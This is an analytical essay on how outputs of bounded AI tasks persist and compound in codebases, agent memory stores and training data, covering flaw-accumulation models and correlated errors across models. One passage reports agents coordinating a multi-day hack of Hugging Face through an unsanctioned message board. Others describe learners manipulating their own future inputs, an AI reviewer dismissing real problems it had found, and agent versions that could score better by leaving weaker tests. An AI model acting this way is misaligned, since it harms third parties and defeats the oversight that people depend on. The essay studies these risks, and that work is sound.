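# Cumulative effects of many small AI contributions to shared systems

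## How a finished task keeps having effects through what it leaves behind

A bounded task is a piece of work that somebody gives an AI system with a fixed scope, time and budget, after which the system stops. Its output often stays, for example as code in a program, a sentence in a scientific paper or a text on which a later model trains. Thousands of such outputs can build up into large shared systems, such as a codebase (all the code of a program) or the scientific literature, whose overall properties no single task or reviewer controls.

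A bounded task can therefore keep having effects after the AI system that worked on it has stopped. Proposals such as the one by the engineer Eric Drexler, which would get general capability from many task-focused services instead of one agent with lasting goals, appeal partly because a task's influence seems to end when the system stops. Stopping does limit that influence, since a stopped system cannot retry, hide anything further or adapt when somebody tries to undo its work. But a limit on how long a process runs does not limit how long its products last. The influence ends with the process only if nothing uses the products afterwards, which is false for most useful work because people commission it in order to use it.

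An episode is one run of an AI system on one bounded task. It produces an artifact, such as a function, a paragraph, or a note, which remains in storage after the episode ends. The artifact has an effect only when a person or system later reads it. The episode's reach therefore depends on how many times the artifact is read, what each reading leads to, and whether any reading produces new artifacts that carry the same content.

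A flaw left by a finished task has the largest effect when later writers copy it, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose each flawed artifact leads on average to *k* further artifacts with the same flaw. The expected total, including the original, is 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1. The expected total is two at *k* = 0.5 and ten at *k* = 0.9, and it has no upper limit when *k* is 1 or more. Real codebases do not have one constant *k*, so these numbers are only illustrative. In this model, the expected total does not depend on the length of the episode that wrote the first flawed artifact.

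### Four kinds of reader

The simplest case is an artifact that a computer runs. The computer carries out the same instructions each time, without judging them. The effects last until somebody replaces the code or its surroundings change so much that it no longer runs. Their scale depends on the number of installations and the permissions each one grants. A script with read access to one folder can do little, while a function in a login service runs whenever anyone logs in. *Harness engineering*, by Lopopolo (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, describes a software product with daily users inside the company and testers outside it. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs tests and proposes changes to a program with little step-by-step direction. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote every line of the product over five months, including the tests and documentation. Each time people open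 the program, they use code from tasks that Codex has already finished.

When a person relies on an artifact, its effects also depend on what that person decides. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, recall a medical case in which a statistical model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had already been treating them more aggressively than others. A doctor who trusted the rating and eased off the treatment would harm these patients and change the records used to build the next model. People read slowly and can only act on so much, which limits the scale of such effects, but a doctor or the maintainer of a widely used program can exceed that limit by deciding for many others. The effects can also outlast the artifact, since a habit or belief can remain after the text that caused it is gone.

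When a later AI episode reads an artifact left by a finished task, it continues from it. The artifact may be code that the agent has to extend or a note that an earlier run left on purpose. It can affect every episode that loads it, for as long as it stays somewhere later episodes look. The space in each episode's context window, the stretch of text a model can take in at once, further limits its reach. Unlike a computer, the model interprets what it reads, so two episodes can do different things with the same note.

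When an artifact is used as training data, it changes a model's parameters, and the model then serves everyone who uses it. No other use of an artifact can multiply its influence as much. Training also dilutes that influence the most, because one document is a tiny part of a training set and developers filter the data and remove duplicates first. Any influence that remains lasts as long as the model is in service, and longer if the model's output is used to train a successor. AI-generated data can degrade or narrow what that successor learns.

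### How coding agents hand work to the next episode

A language model keeps nothing from one run to the next unless the surrounding software supplies the information again. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." Building a large program takes more than one session, so developers have the model record the state of the work at the end of each session and read that record in the next.

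A 2026 Anthropic engineering post describes experiments in which agents passed work from one session to the next. An initializer agent broke a specification into a list of tasks, and a coding agent then built one feature at a time, leaving files that carried the context into the next session. Between sessions, the software cleared the context window and started a fresh agent with a structured hand-over containing the previous agent's state and the next steps. The reset was needed because Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost coherence on long tasks and tended to wrap up early as it approached its supposed context limit. The hand-over therefore had to contain enough for the next agent to continue the work cleanly. With the later Claude Opus 4.5, the engineer could drop the resets and run one continuous session, so such hand-overs are partly a workaround for the weaknesses of particular models.

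But the files survived the resets. In the newer design, a planner agent expands a prompt of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator builds from it, and an evaluator tests the result. The agents communicate by writing and reading files. In one run, the planner turned a single sentence into sixteen features spread over ten rounds of work. The engineer kept the planner away from technical detail, out of concern that a mistake in the specification would cascade into everything built on it. The planner works only briefly at the start, but all the later work relies on the document it writes.

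Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes an "auto memory" of notes that Claude writes for its own later sessions. Claude saves the user's preferences and corrections, decisions that it could not work out from the code, and pointers to outside information. An index file lists the notes, and each new session loads its first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first. Claude opens the detailed files when it needs them. The notes stay on one machine and have no expiry date, so they remain until the user or Claude edits or deletes them.

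GitHub, a website where developers keep code in shared stores called repositories, opened the memory feature of Copilot, its coding assistant, to all paying users as a public preview in January (GitHub, 2026). The code reviewer and the command-line tool can use memories that the coding agent stores, and the software checks each memory against the current code before using it. In an example from GitHub's post explaining the design (GitHub, 2026), a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes that somebody reviews before merging it into the shared code, changes the same version number in a client file, a server file and a documentation page. The reviewing agent stores a memory that the version numbers in all three must match, with citations to the code locations.

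According to the preview notice, Copilot's memories expire after 28 days. GitHub's documentation specifies that the software deletes an entry that goes unused for 28 days, and that the timer may reset each time Copilot validates and uses the entry. An entry that stays relevant could therefore last indefinitely. Claude Code's notes have no time limit, but they reach fewer people than Copilot's entries, which are shared by everyone who uses memory in the repository.

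Copilot can also take facts from pull requests that were closed without merging. A reviewer who rejected a contribution may assume that nothing of it remains when a fact from it is still in the memory store. GitHub's safeguard is the validation step, which lets a fact affect Copilot's behaviour only if the current code still supports it. This is a reasonable filter against stale or rejected ideas, but a bad convention that the code does follow would pass. The stored fact then encourages more code in the same style, which keeps the fact valid.

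Over many sessions, a store of memory notes also gathers "duplicates, contradictions, and stale entries", according to Anthropic's documentation as quoted in Vectorize's *Claude Code Memory*. To address this, Anthropic offers a feature, still a research preview, in which Claude reads the store and cleans it up, so another AI episode reads what the earlier ones left.

Runs can also influence one another when nobody has provided a channel for it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines an incident in which OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned shared message board to coordinate a several-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Limiting each run does not limit what agents do together through such a board.

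### Long-term effects without long-term goals

None of these effects requires an AI system to aim at anything beyond its task. In GitHub's example, a person or agent first typed the version number by hand into three files. The program worked and the tests passed, but every release since then has needed three matching edits, and missing one introduces a fault. Whoever typed the number need not have thought about the next release. The effect lasts because the codebase stays in use and new releases keep coming. The agent in the example responds by adding another artifact, a reminder about the three files, when defining the number in one place would have made the reminder unnecessary.

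When AI systems or their outputs are selected by results, and earlier outputs affect later results, selection can favour outputs that change later inputs, again without any system planning it. This is the main subject of a 2020 paper by Krueger and colleagues, who use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. Their motivating example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict. The shift need not be bad. A collision alarm that works, for example, also changes its own data by preventing collisions. The problem arises when designers did not intend the learner to improve its score by changing its inputs and believe that it cannot. An incentive can be present yet *hidden* from a given learner, meaning that the learner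 would not learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training. A change in the training method can then reveal it.

To find out when this happens, the researchers built two very small "unit tests". In the one for supervised learning, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step and is scored by squared error. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. The second number always has variance 1. The first has variance σ² in the normal state and zero variance in a special state, which the world enters for the next step whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number. Such a prediction adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes σ² a step later, so it lowers the total error over time whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. A learner that discovers this uses its predictions to arrange its own future inputs.

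The test for reinforcement learning, where a learner improves from rewards, is a prisoner's dilemma against one's own past. The reward is 1 if the agent cooperated in the previous round, minus ½ if it cooperates now, minus a constant ½:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more in the present round, but cooperating always adds 1 to the next round's reward. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −½. The researchers set the agent to count only the present reward, so it is meant to defect, and an agent that mostly cooperates fails.

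Plain learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. After each interval, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth and slightly varies the copies' learning settings. The learners' scores still measured the same thing, but with large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed the tests by sacrificing present performance to improve the inputs they would get later.

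Population-based training produced failures even when the selector's interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happens because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so it is already receiving the benefit, and the selector counts that benefit in the policy's favor. They tested their two explanations separately. A different outer loop, which adds up reward over the interval, produced failures only when the interval was longer than one step. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, has no outer loop. It still ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, but only from a starting point chosen to make that possible.

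Their remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the learners through several copies of the environment. If a learner changes its environment for later benefit, a different learner gets that benefit. In the unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour, cooperation, to nearly the level of the plain algorithms, except with ten learners and the shortest interval, where it still reached as much as 20%.

The remedy did not help in their third experiment, a toy news recommender in which showing an article raises interest in its topic and drives away users who dislike it. Population-based training raised accuracy faster but also shifted the audience and its interests faster. When learners with the same accuracy were compared, it caused more shift only at accuracies above 60%. The authors think the remedy is unsuited to this setting because the copies drift apart, so what works in one may not work in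 another.

These are tiny models in worlds built to contain the shortcut, and the results are not direct evidence about large language models. By analogy, though, I think the same structure applies to any developer who compares versions of a coding agent by how well each does over months in the same codebase. A version that leaves clean code behind would score better on later tasks, which is welcome, but so would one that leaves weaker tests, since later changes pass them more easily. The counterpart of context swapping would be to score each version on codebases that a different version has been maintaining. But codebases diverge as people and agents work on them, and divergence is the paper's explanation for why context swapping did not work in the recommender.

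### What inspection and deletion can undo

Defenders of bounded tasks can reasonably reply that an agent's lasting effects are easier to oversee when it stops after every task. An agent that runs for months holds its plans partly in internal activations that nobody can yet read reliably, and partly in a working context that changes all the time. If the agent stops after every task, anything that can still have an effect is in files. People can read files, compare versions, see who accepted a change and when, and revert or delete it. Inspecting a file doesn't change it, whereas a running agent might notice the inspection and behave differently. The gap between tasks also lets an overseer examine the whole state while nothing is changing, which is impossible with an agent that runs continuously.

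Much of what a finished task leaves behind can be undone, as far as the computer and later AI episodes are concerned. If nothing else depends on a merged change yet, reverting the commit (the recorded change) puts the program back where it was. Claude Code's memory files are plain text, a command lists them, and a timestamp shows when Claude last wrote each one. On GitHub, an administrator can delete a stored fact for everyone at once in a repository's settings. Once the change or memory is removed, its effect ends the next time the computer or an AI reads the files or stored facts, provided that no copies remain.

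An AI agent's memory can remain stored after a developer asks the agent to forget it. According to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, the documentation for its code editor, such a request only downvotes a memory stored in the cloud, and permanent removal takes a separate step in the GitHub settings. Under this design, which Microsoft could change, a developer who only made the request would have good reason to think the entry was gone.

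Once other code calls a faulty function, or a faulty script has converted a database, a revert no longer restores the earlier state, and someone has to repair everything built since. Withdrawing a text also does not undo its effect on people who have already read it. Krueger and colleagues cite experiments in which a single exposure to a false news story made readers more likely to believe it, and others in which repetition raised belief in wrong trivia even among people who could later identify it as wrong. Similarly, deleting a document does not remove its contribution from a model that has already trained on it.

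An overseer who reads an artifact also learns only part of what they want to know. The text of ordinary code determines what the computer will do, even if working that out is laborious, but the text of a note to a later episode doesn't determine what the model reading it will do. Anthropic's documentation describes such notes and instructions as context that Claude tries to follow, without a guarantee, and warns that Claude may pick arbitrarily between two contradictory instructions. The note's effect depends on the internal state of the next model that reads it, which the defence counted as unreadable. The reasons behind a note can also be lost while the note remains, because Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but not the memory files.

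Finally, someone has to inspect the work. Lopopolo's team estimates that it built its product in about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. If a change used to take five hours to write and one hour to review, it would now take half an hour to write, and the review would take twice as long as the writing. A team that wants to keep its speed will be tempted to cut the review or hand it to another AI system. Anthropic's engineer tried using an AI evaluator. At first, it identified real problems, convinced itself that they did not matter, and approved the work. Several rounds of tuning improved it, but it still missed bugs in deeply nested features.

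## Why contributions that each pass review can add up to a faulty system

Even if a competent reviewer reads every contribution carefully and rejects each one that is not worth having, the program can still become insecure, slow or hard to change, because the reviewer judges changes one at a time, without anyone assessing their combined effect.

The economist Alfred Kahn described outcomes of this kind in a 1966 essay, "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells, with extracts, his example of the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. The trains ran in all weathers but were slow and uncomfortable, so people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. The railway could not cover its costs and closed the line in May 1959, to the dismay of the same people. Each traveller had decided about one trip, assuming that the train would still be there for the next,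 while the railway alone decided whether to keep the line, based on ticket sales.

Kahn argued that if a hundred consumers each choose x, and the market responds with a large decision X that equals 100x, those consumers would not necessarily have voted for X. He blamed "the narrowness of the contexts" in which people make such choices. As a test, he proposed asking each resident how much they would pledge every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service. If the pledges came to more than people had been spending, the closure was a market failure.

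A team that merges changes one by one is in the travellers' position, except that it owns the whole program and could ask the large question at any time, but its routine includes no step for doing so.

### Flaws that arrive faster than anyone removes them

Suppose a codebase accepts N = 1,000 changes a month, and 1% of them carry a flaw that the reviewer missed (r = 1%), so ten new flaws arrive each month. Suppose also that the team finds and removes a share *k* = 5% of the existing flaws each month. With 40 flaws in the codebase, the team removes two a month and the total grows by eight. With 200, it removes ten, which matches the ten new ones, and the total stays at 200. In general, the total settles at rN/*k*. It gets there slowly. A codebase that starts with no flaws has about 92 after one year and 142 after two.

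Suppose the team now adopts coding agents, and the share of flawed changes halves to 0.5% while the number of changes rises to 4,000 a month. Twenty flaws then arrive each month, and the number of flaws in the program climbs towards 400, twice what it was, even though each change is less likely to be flawed. To stay at 200, the team would have to cut the flaw rate to 0.25%, or find and remove a tenth of the program's flaws every month.

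Whether 400 flaws are worse than 200 depends on who encounters them. Four thousand changes a month also produce a larger program, so there may be fewer flaws per function, and a customer who uses one function may be better off. But an attacker needs only one way in, so every additional exploitable flaw helps them.

The model is optimistic in assuming that *k* is constant. Removing 5% of 400 flaws takes about twice the work of removing 5% of 200, so repair effort has to grow with the backlog, but the time people have for repairs doesn't. If the team can instead repair at most 12 flaws a month, the backlog shrinks while ten arrive each month, but grows by eight a month without limit once twenty arrive. The table starts both versions of the model at 200 flaws, when the agents arrive.

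| Months after the change | Team removes 5% of flaws a month | Team repairs 12 flaws a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 12 | 292 | 296 |
| 24 | 342 | 392 |
| 60 | 391 | 680 |
| Eventually | 400 | no limit |

After a year, the two versions differ by four flaws. A team could not tell by counting its known defects which version it was in.

Repairs are changes too, and some of them introduce flaws of their own. If one repair in four does, 12 repairs a month remove only nine flaws net, which is too few to keep up with even the original ten arrivals. Salon's *A unified theory of software evolution* (2002) quotes a description of this pattern by Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system. Maintainers spend more and more of their effort on flaws that earlier fixes introduced, and "sooner or later the fixing ceases to gain any ground."

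Belady and Lehman (1976), in *A model of large program development*, built an early formal version from the release history of the same system. In each interval, maintainers remove some of the existing faults and introduce new ones. The model classifies faults by their history. A fault may be left over from the original design, may have come in with the repair of such a fault, or may have survived an attempt to repair that one. Each round splits every class in two, so the number of classes doubles even if the number of faults stays the same. The defect count can therefore stay level while defects become harder to trace.

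They also derived a limit on a program's size. Let *h* be the hours of work available each month, *R* the hours per repair, *F* the faults introduced per hour of work, and *D* the faults that arise per module each month. As the program grows, repairs take up more of the hours, and at *h*(1 − *FR*)/(*RD*) modules none remain for new code. With invented values of 1,000 hours, 5 hours per repair, 0.05 faults per hour and 0.01 faults per module per month, the limit is 15,000 modules.

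If the workforce is later cut to 600 hours, the limit falls to 9,000 modules. A program that has already reached 12,000 modules then produces 150 faults a month, but the remaining staff can repair only 120. Belady and Lehman were writing about human programmers, but the same calculation applies to a company that builds a large program with plenty of agent time and later has less agent time to maintain it.

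### Limits crossed in steps too small to notice

A contribution can also do harm without containing a flaw. Suppose a web page loads in 120 milliseconds, and the team has promised customers that it will take no more than 200. Each change to the page is useful but adds 1 millisecond. An automatic alarm compares each version with the previous one and fires only if the load time rises by more than 5 milliseconds, so it never fires. After 80 changes the page takes 200 milliseconds to load, and the next change breaks the promise. The page reaches that limit in four months at 20 changes a month, but in one month at 80.

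A more sensitive alarm would require many measurements, because loading times vary from one load to the next. If they vary with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds, the team needs about 450 loads of each version before a difference of 1 millisecond equals three standard errors, and it would have to repeat this for every change. Comparing the current total with the limit takes far fewer loads, but it stops only the change that pushes the total over the limit, which added no more time than each of the 80 changes before it.

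*The tyranny of small steps*, by Haraldsson, Sverdrup and colleagues, describes the same behaviour in land use and resource planning. An overseeing authority lets small activities pass within a grey area called the "tolerance zone". Local authorities approve these activities one at a time, each too small for the overseer to observe, until the zone is used up. The overseer then stops all further development, revises the rules and creates a new tolerance zone. A software team also creates a new tolerance zone when it raises the limit from 200 milliseconds to 250.

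The loss of New England's marshes shows how much damage small decisions can do when nobody keeps track of the total. Between 1950 and 1970, almost half of the coastal marshland in Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared. Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, attributes the loss to hundreds of separate conversions of small tracts, and thinks the public would probably have chosen preservation if anyone had asked. He calls the large decision "an accretion of these small decisions". His second example is the Florida Everglades, where canals, roads, wells and retirement villages each did a little damage. By 1982 it was unclear how anyone could reverse it.

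*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) reports a pattern consistent with this kind of accumulation. By early 2026, the memory use of functions with much AI-written code had grown to nearly 1.36 times its baseline, compared with 1.25 times for human-written functions. Computing time had grown to about 1.31 times its baseline, compared with 1.25. Reviewers were attentive, raising nearly twice as many blocking objections to AI-generated changes as to human ones, but once merged, the AI-generated changes were slightly less likely to be rolled back. Teams roll back changes when they notice a problem, and gradual growth in memory use is easy to miss. The comparison does not show that the growth came in small steps, and the functions on which people use AI may differ from the rest.

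### Sound parts that fail together

The total flaws and delay grow in proportion to the number of changes, but conflicts between changes can grow faster because any two changes might conflict. One thousand changes form 499,500 pairs, and 4,000 form nearly eight million. If one pair in 100,000 conflicted (another invented rate), 1,000 changes would contain about five conflicts and 4,000 would contain about 80. Most pairs never interact in a well-divided program, which lowers the rate, but four times as many changes still make about sixteen times as many pairs.

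A team that merges changes one at a time and reruns all its tests after each merge checks every change against those already merged, but it misses conflicts that no test exercises. It also misses conflicts between changes that agents write at the same time, each working from a copy of the program without the other's work, unless somebody tests the two together. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of one agent renaming a field in an interface while another writes code that uses the old name. The two edits touch different lines and merge without a conflict warning, but the merged program is broken. The paper proposes giving agents that run at the same time separate areas of the code, and merging a change to an interface before the changes that use it. Someone has to declare those areas in advance, because inferring them automatically remains an open problem.

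Benchmarks that score one task at a time cannot show failures that appear only when contributions are combined, so researchers have begun to build some that test combined work. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) merges patches written by independent coding agents and, when they merge cleanly, runs hidden tests on the result. *CooperBench* (2026) gives two agents a feature each, merges their work and runs the tests for both features. A small model resolves trivial merge conflicts before the tests run, so what remains is more likely to be real disagreement between the two solutions.

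Some combinations of changes fail even though each part does what its author intended. Suppose a website calls a service, which calls a second service, which calls a third, which queries a database. Three teams each make their own service try a failed request up to three times. Each change is good practice on its own, because if one attempt in ten fails by chance, three attempts all fail only once in a thousand. But when the database stops answering, the first service calls the second three times, the second calls the third three times for each of those calls, and the third queries the database three times for each call it receives. One visitor's click becomes 27 queries. If the database can handle 1,000 queries a second and normally receives 400, a short outage can raise the load to 10,800, and the database may stay overloaded after the original fault has gone. Reviewers could not have objected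 to the 27 attempts because that number isn't written anywhere in the code, and each change sets only a limit of three.

Security can fail in the same way. An agent adds a page that exports customer records for the accounts department. The page asks for no password, and the reviewer accepts this because only the company's internal network can reach it. Months later, another change lets outside partners use a support tool by routing their traffic through that network. Its reviewer confirms that the support tool requires a login. The partners, and anyone who gets into a partner's system, can now download the customer records. Neither change contains an error, but the first relied on an unwritten assumption about the network that the second made false.

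### Which guarantees survive combination

Engineers can prevent some of these failures with contracts. A contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. If the components' guarantees cover one another's assumptions, a person or a tool can reason about the whole system from the contracts without reading the code. The export page's contract would state that every request comes from a member of staff, and the network's contract would guarantee it. The routing change removes that guarantee, so a tool that compares contracts would stop the change even if its author did not know about the export page.

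If a program obeys a design rule today and nobody merges a change that breaks it, the program will still obey the rule after any number of changes. A position paper, *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026), gives an example of what can happen when changes aren't checked against such rules. A web application's design requires all database access to go through one layer. A user asks a coding agent to speed up the product catalogue, and the agent adds a cache that queries the database directly. The program compiles, the tests pass, and the catalogue loads faster. The damage might appear only later, for instance when someone adds access control to the database layer and the catalogue's query bypasses it. The paper proposes giving agents these design rules in machine-readable form and comparing their plans against them, but it doesn't measure how well this works.

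Contracts can also cover quantities that add up, by giving each component a budget. If 40 components run in sequence and each guarantees to take at most 5 milliseconds, the page takes at most 200 milliseconds. A rule that only the outermost service may retry would reduce the 27 queries to three.

Other properties cannot be checked one contribution at a time. Suppose a company publishes the total pay of a ten-person department, and later, in a different report, the total for the nine people below its head. Neither figure reveals what any individual earns, but subtracting one from the other gives the head's salary. To catch this, a reviewer of the second report would need to know everything the company had already released. Freedom from deadlock is another such property. Two routines that lock the same two records in opposite order both work when run alone, but can wait for each other forever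 when run together. A program-wide rule that every routine must lock records in one fixed order lets a reviewer check each routine by itself again.

There is no agreed contract for how easy a program should be to change. Belady and Lehman measured complexity by the fraction of a program's modules that maintainers had to handle for each release, a measure they called "clearly inadequate". On their fitted curve, that fraction rises from about 14% in the earliest releases of OS/360 to about two thirds by the twenty-first. It describes the whole program over its history and can't be calculated for a single change.

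### What is as old as software and what AI adds

Lehman went on to formulate eight laws of software evolution for programs that people use to do something in the real world. In *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited*, the first law is that such a program must be continually adapted or it becomes less and less satisfactory. The second is that as a program evolves, "its complexity increases unless work is done to maintain or reduce it." Lehman's explanation is that changes pile up and multiply the dependencies between parts without any overall pattern. The seventh law is that quality declines, partly because assumptions built into a program become false as the world changes. Contracts can decay in the same way, because stated assumptions can go out of date as easily as unstated ones.

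The evidence for the laws is weaker than the word "law" suggests. Lehman concedes that he had only about twenty data points for even the best-documented system, and that he called the results laws partly on strong intuition. Herraiz (2013) notes in a review that most studies testing the laws came after Lehman fixed their wording in 1996. One such study, which examined long program histories, confirmed only continuing change and continuing growth. For each of the other six laws, including increasing complexity, it found either contrary evidence or a need for a more precise definition. The second law is therefore better read as a warning about neglected maintenance than as a prediction for every program.

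A system can become faulty in any of these ways without AI. AI first increases the volume of changes. With more changes each month, every margin is used up sooner, many more pairs of changes can interact, and more flaws enter the system unless the flaw rate falls in proportion.

Speed is a separate problem, because people's understanding of a program does not keep pace with the code. In the OS/360 data, maintainers could add about 400 modules in a release. The three releases that exceeded this led to an unplanned clean-up release, slipped schedules, disappointing performance and, in one case, the splitting of the system in two. Under Lehman's fifth law, such limits come from how quickly everyone involved can absorb the changes. That limit also slowed the writing when people wrote the code, but agents can keep adding code long after the people responsible have stopped understanding it.

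Review has a similar limit. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a figure from Google, where the average change needs about 60 minutes of active attention between being sent for review and submitted. At that rate, 1,000 changes a month take up about six full-time people, and 4,000 take up 25. The paper argues that requiring a human to read every line would cap output at what humans can review. It also raises the question of what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it, which is serious if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

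AI systems also have little memory of earlier design decisions. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes many coding agents as episodic, meaning that they use feedback to solve the current task but approach the next one no differently. Human programmers also forget and change jobs, but a long-standing team usually has someone who remembers why, for example, the export page asks for no password. A memory note can preserve that reason only if an agent writes it during one task and the agent on a later task reads it.

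Agents could also speed up repair. Belady and Lehman divided maintenance into "progressive" work, which adds features or removes faults, and "antiregressive" work, such as documentation and restructuring, which keeps later changes manageable. They wrote that managers find it hard to inspire people to do antiregressive work because it brings no direct short-term benefit. Agents don't need that motivation, so a team could set one to restructure code every night. In the stock model, this would raise the repair rate along with the number of changes. If the team removed 10% of flaws a month instead of 5%, the system would still settle at 200 flaws with 4,000 changes a month and a flaw rate of 0.5%. For that, the agents would have to find flaws that review had missed, and somebody would have to keep paying for work that adds no features.

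## Errors that many AI contributions have in common

The previous section modeled only the average rates at which flaws arrive and are repaired, but two codebases with the same averages can carry very different risks. A thousand changes by fifty programmers reflect the habits of fifty people, but if one model writes all thousand, a single mistaken habit can put the same flaw into many of them. Such mistakes are correlated errors, which tend to occur together because the contributions come from the same or similar models.

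### The same average with a wider spread

Suppose that each of *n* contributions is flawed with probability *p*, and let *c* be the average correlation between one contribution being flawed and another being flawed. If *c* is 0, a flaw in one gives no information about the others. If *c* is 1, they are all flawed or all sound. Each contribution adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the number of flawed contributions, and each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs adds *c* times as much again. The total is

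*n* *p* (1 − *p*) [1 + (*n* − 1) *c*]

For *n* = 1,000 and *p* = 1%, the expected number of flawed contributions is 10 for any value of *c*. The standard deviation is about 3 when errors are independent and about 22 when *c* = 0.05. A correlation of 0.05 is weak for any one pair, but its effect adds up over nearly a million ordered pairs.

For a shared system, the wider spread means that most batches have fewer flaws than average and a few have many more. For example, the standard deviation would be about 22 if there were a one-in-six chance that the model had a bad habit that spoiled 60 of the thousand changes, and there were no flaws otherwise. A team that can repair 12 flaws a month would usually keep up with ten independent flaws, but would need five months to repair 60. If the habit persisted, the next thousand changes would add another 60.

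Producing more contributions does little to reduce the uncertainty that correlated errors cause. Among 100,000 independent contributions, the flawed share would be 1%, give or take 0.03 percentage points. If the errors had a pairwise correlation of *c* = 0.05, it would be 1%, give or take 2.2 points, almost the same uncertainty as with a thousand contributions.

Now suppose that fifty programmers, no more careful than the model, write 20 changes each. Their habits are as strong as the model's, so *c* is 0.05 between two changes by the same person, but it is zero between changes by different people. The standard deviation is then only about 4.4, because each programmer's bad habits affect only 20 changes.

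Human programmers' errors are not fully independent either. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) recounts a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same program without communicating. In a million tests, their versions failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. Models may still share more errors than people do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three developers' models on 568 forecasting questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human figures come from older research on other questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

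### Mistakes that models share

Most of the evidence concerns different models working on the same task, which is not quite the *c* in the formula. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another, Helm. On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

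Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers would tempt any model or person.

Code gives a cleaner test because a program can fail in many ways. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 contest-style problems in five programming languages, and kept the programs that passed three basic tests. About 66% of pairs failed the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance, and 72% did so on inputs at the limits of what the problem allowed. Changing the model reduced the overlap somewhat, but changing the prompt made almost no difference.

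Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents. Five agent systems, working in three programming languages, wrote 48 versions that passed a 200-case entry test, and the researchers ran each version on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently.

Much of the overlap came from one geometry mistake. The specification required the smallest circle that contains three points, but many versions computed the circle that passes through all three, which is larger when the points form an obtuse triangle. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs by several agents.

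Invented package names show both how much models differ and how much they have in common. Programmers build on packages, ready-made components that a tool downloads by name from a public registry. A large language model (LLM) sometimes names a package that does not exist, and an attacker can then register that name and publish malicious code under it. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave about 40,000 programming prompts to each of five models from four developers and checked the package names in their answers against the main Python and JavaScript registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of each model's package mentions were invented names.

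On average, two models shared only about 22% of their combined invented package names, but 104 names were common to all five models. Those 104 were fewer than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but made up about 42% of all mentions of invented names. Churilov suggests that every model learned the same mistake from tutorials that call a package by an informal name, although the experiment could not test this.

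Models can differ in most of their rare mistakes and still share the common ones, which may explain why two papers report opposite results. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that different models tend to produce distinct types of bug on the same task. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) gave three models identical requests for small automation scripts and found the same classes of security flaw in the same kinds of script, with only three flaws unique to one model.

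Evidence that one model repeats a flaw across different tasks comes closer to the *c* of the formula. Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, studied 1,050 web applications and similar programs generated by six models. For each model, they listed the flaws that static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it) tended to find behind each visible feature, such as a login form or a file upload. They then used the list to predict hidden flaws in other programs by the same model from their visible features alone. Even for a category of application left out when making the list, at least one prediction was right in up to 86% of programs. This measure is lenient and counts scanner warnings, not successful attacks, but the method would fail if the model's flaws were unrelated from one program to the next.

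### Sameness in text and ideas

AI outputs can also be similar without being wrong. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gave language models 100 open-ended requests, which have no single right answer, and measured how close the responses were in meaning. Responses from the same model repeated each other, and responses from different models were often very similar, sometimes sharing whole phrases.

A reply, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), objects that a similarity score means little without a suitable comparison. Its reproduction used 50 responses from each of 15 models on each of 12 topics, and the responses on every topic formed more than two clusters.

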